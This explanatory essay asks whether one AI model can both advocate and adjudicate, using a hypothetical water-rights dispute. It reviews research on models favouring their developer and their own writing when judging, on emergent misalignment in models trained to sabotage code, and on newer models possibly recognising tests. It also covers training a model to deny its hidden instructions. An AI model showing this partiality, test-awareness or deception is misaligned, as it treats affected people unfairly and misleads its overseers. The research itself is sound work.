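Courts don't let a lawyer argue for a client and then judge that client's claim. The same objection doesn't automatically apply to two copies of a model, because they don't share a client, a fee or a memory of the earlier work. But both copies had the same training, so they would share any bias towards their developer, any preference for their own style of writing and any habits learned for the other role.

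### How far models favour their developer

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for developer partiality, a model's tendency to favour the company that built it. The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had three models from each company discuss them, using 25 prompts. One prompt asked how the user should change their behaviour towards the company in the story. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 by how favourable they were to the company.

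Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models treat every company more favourably than other models do. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for the story, the model, the prompt and the judge when measuring how much more favourably each model treated its own developer than other companies. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 means the model was as favourable as possible to its developer and as unfavourable as possible to the others, a gap of four points on the five-point scale.

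| Model | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | +0.183 | +0.161 to +0.205 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.133 | +0.109 to +0.157 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | +0.037 | +0.014 to +0.062 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | +0.031 | +0.007 to +0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.000 | −0.023 to +0.020 |

Grok's score corresponds to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, and the scores for Claude and GPT-5.5 each correspond to a little over 0.1. Gemini's interval includes zero, so there is no evidence that it favours Google.

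The experiment doesn't explain the differences. A company might train a model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for example by using text written by employees. A model might also develop this tendency without either kind of training. At the four companies whose models were partial, the newest models were the least partial. This could be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

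Data centres often use water for cooling, so an AI company could easily become a fourth claimant in the water case. A lean as small as Claude's might not change the award, but Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect it, and a hospital that lost water to the developer would have only one award to examine. The House of Lords avoided this problem in Lord Cottenham's case by holding that his shares disqualified him whether or not they had influenced him. By the same rule, a model should not decide a case in which its developer or a direct competitor is a party.

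Claude Opus 4.7 once did something similar by itself, when it cited a conflict of interest and declined to say whether a user should boycott Anthropic. An authority can't count on this, because only two of the 21 models disclosed who had made them, and those two did so only sometimes.

A developer can also have a stake in a decision without being a party to it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured how much models favour their own company's products when they write software. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a bias of 19 percentage points when it answered directly and 39 when it worked as an agent. GPT-5.4's bias was close to zero when it answered directly and 7 points when it worked as an agent. Google's models showed no partiality about bad news, but a ministry should still be wary of asking one of them which company's technology to buy.

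### Whether AI judges prefer their own writing

Hiring already comes close to having one model argue and decide the same case, because applicants use AI to write their résumés and employers use it to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people and had several models rewrite them. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. A 10 per cent chance would rise to between 12 and 16 per cent.

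These models might favour their own writing in particular or AI writing in general. When Xu and colleagues compared résumés from different models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by AI. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77 per cent of the time, while people did so 36 per cent of the time. Models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public.

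A household that writes its own hardship letter may therefore be at a disadvantage whichever supplier the authority uses.

Newer models seem to favour their own work more clearly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that ranking a good answer highly did not in itself count as bias. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias was three places.

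All eight models favoured their own answers when ranking, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 0.97. Showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the average bias. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so a model that ranked its own answer higher may sometimes have been right.

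Precise criteria don't fully prevent models from favouring their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that software can check, such as a ban on commas. When an answer failed a requirement, some models were over 50 per cent more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced this bias but did not remove it.

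Models can also favour answers from other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older models, and no judge saw its own answers. Support for an answer was still 3 to 8 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Familiarity seems to explain much of this, because the effect shrank by 61 per cent once the researchers adjusted for how predictable each judge found the text. An authority that uses a supplier's large model to check the same supplier's small one therefore doesn't get a fully independent opinion.

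The best evidence against self-preference comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models did no writing, but each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The models' preference for their own choices disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little to be informative. But labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's still raised its scores by about 0.3 to 0.6 points, even when the label was false.

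Much of the bias therefore seems to come from style. The water authority could reduce it at little cost by having claimants enter their figures and evidence on a standard form, and by hiding which model helped them. A form works for meter readings but less well for an unusual hardship, which a claimant may need to explain in a letter to a human reader.

Agencies that choose models by neutrality scores face the same problem. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a model from Cohere rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than two other judges did.

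### How training for one job could affect the other

A model keeps what it learned while training for another job, even though a standard form can hide its style. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of how training for one job affects a model's behavior in another. In this theory, a language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches it to simulate many characters, from real politicians to fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Each training example then serves as evidence of what sort of character the Assistant is.

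The theory helps explain a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to put security flaws in code, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people. A person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training pushed the Assistant towards a malicious character. When the prompts openly asked for insecure code, the training did not have this effect. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

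They don't discuss a model that both argues and judges, but their theory suggests that if a developer rewards one-sided arguments without giving any context, the model may learn that the Assistant is a partisan. If the developer instead explains in every example that the model represents the farms at a hearing where others speak for the hospital, the model should be more likely to learn the character of a professional who can do either job. Some English barristers, for example, also sit as part-time judges.

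Confidentiality needs similar care. Marks and colleagues warn that training a model to deny knowledge of its secret instructions could make the Assistant more willing to lie. It is safer to train it to say that it can't discuss them. By the same reasoning, a developer should train the farms' agent to keep quiet about the smallest award the farms would accept, but not to deny that they have a minimum. Otherwise the authority's AI might become less honest too.

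Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains, and think much heavier training could make the theory less useful. But some newer experiments support parts of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that was present before any harmful training. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of broadly harmful behaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the pattern to the original model produced such behaviour up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

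Developers may also be able to predict how far training in one area will change a model's behaviour in others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the same relationship between behaviour in trained and untrained areas across different model families, including Qwen and Llama. Changes such as shorter training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less. For unsafe behaviour, however, training only the later layers of the network limited the spread while preserving what the model learned.

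Good conduct can also spread from one area to others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that models trained to behave safely on two subjects, harassment and illegal activity, also improved on subjects left out of the training. Training a model to be an impartial allocator might likewise make it more considerate in other jobs, but it might also make the farms' agent too even-handed to argue their case well.

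A model that serves in both roles has to keep them distinct, and harmful training might damage its ability to do so. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow harmful training can both make the Assistant worse and blur the differences between the characters a model plays.

Arguing honestly for a client isn't harmful, so it may spread much less than sabotage does. None of these experiments trained a model as an advocate and then tested it as a judge.

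### Instructions, variants or different suppliers

A public body that wants to keep the two jobs apart can write separate instructions, buy a separately trained variant or use another supplier.

| Problem | One model, separate instructions | Separate variants from one supplier | Different suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour to the developer | Remains | Probably remains | Avoidable if the deciding model's developer has no stake |
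| Preference for its own writing | Reduced at best | Probably reduced | Reduced, but a general taste for AI writing may remain |
| Spillover from training as an advocate | Remains | Avoidable if the variant skips that training | Avoidable if the deciding model never had that training |
| Shared mistakes | Remain | Mostly remain | Partly remain |

Instructions are easy to write, and the authority can publish them. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore where a résumé came from, and also combined the main model's vote with those of smaller models. These methods reduced the preference for AI-written résumés over human ones by 17 to 63 per cent. That is useful, but even the best result left more than a third of the bias.

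Instructions may also fail to keep something a model learned in training confined to one role. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites an OpenAI case in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model.

Separate variants go further, because the developer can train each one for its job. One example is Claude Gov, which Anthropic offers only to US national security customers. In *Embracing A World Of Many AI Personalities*, Nolan, a technology consultant, compares it and the commercial Claude to identical twins who turned out differently because of small differences in training. Nolan states no inside knowledge of that training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far the models' values differ. Restricting access to a government model also makes it harder for people subject to its decisions to test it.

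Two versions of a model can also differ without having different values. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. We can't infer from these differences in safeguards and access whether one version is a fairer judge. A water authority offered a "government edition" should therefore ask whether the supplier changed the model's training or only its safeguards and access.

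The simplest way to deal with a developer's stake in a case is to use another supplier. Avoiding a match between the authority's model and a claimant's is harder. If the hospital's agent runs on an OpenAI model, the farms' on Anthropic's and the households' on Google's, a model from any of those suppliers would match one claimant's. The authority could use a panel with one model from each, so that every claimant has one related judge. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's composition changed 18.5 per cent of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

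A panel of copies would add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of a model made the same forecasting errors, and found an average correlation of 0.679. The number of independent forecasters that *N* copies are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different suppliers should do better, but their models often learn from similar data. Research reviewed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) suggests that shared training data can lead different systems to fail the same people.

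### Swapping the roles and auditing shared errors

Researchers could test the arrangement on a set of water disputes with documented facts and a vague rule about hardship. Three models from different suppliers would take turns writing each party's claim, and all three would decide every case. If the farms receive 330 units when the model that wrote their claim also decides the case, and 318 when the other models decide it, then having the same model in both roles gains them 12 units. Repeating the test with standard forms would show whether removing the writing style removes the advantage.

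A second test would check whether training a model as an advocate biases its judgment. Researchers would train one copy of a model on arguments for farms with no context, and another on the same arguments with its role as an advocate made clear. Both copies, and a third without this training, would then judge the same disputes. If only the first copy favoured farms more than the third did, developers could safely train one model for both jobs by making the role clear. If the first two both did, the authority would have good reason to use a separate model.

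The authority also needs to know whether a second supplier's model would catch the first one's mistakes. An auditor could give both models 100 old cases with known answers. If each gets ten wrong and their errors are independent, both should fail on about one case. If both fail on seven, the second model looks like a poor check.

But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the result depends on what counts as independent. If all the errors fall among 20 especially hard cases, and each model gets half of those wrong, two independent models would share about five errors, so seven is not much worse than expected. The auditor should therefore compare the models' errors on cases of similar difficulty. The second model would still miss seven of the first one's ten mistakes, so the authority would need people to review the hard cases.
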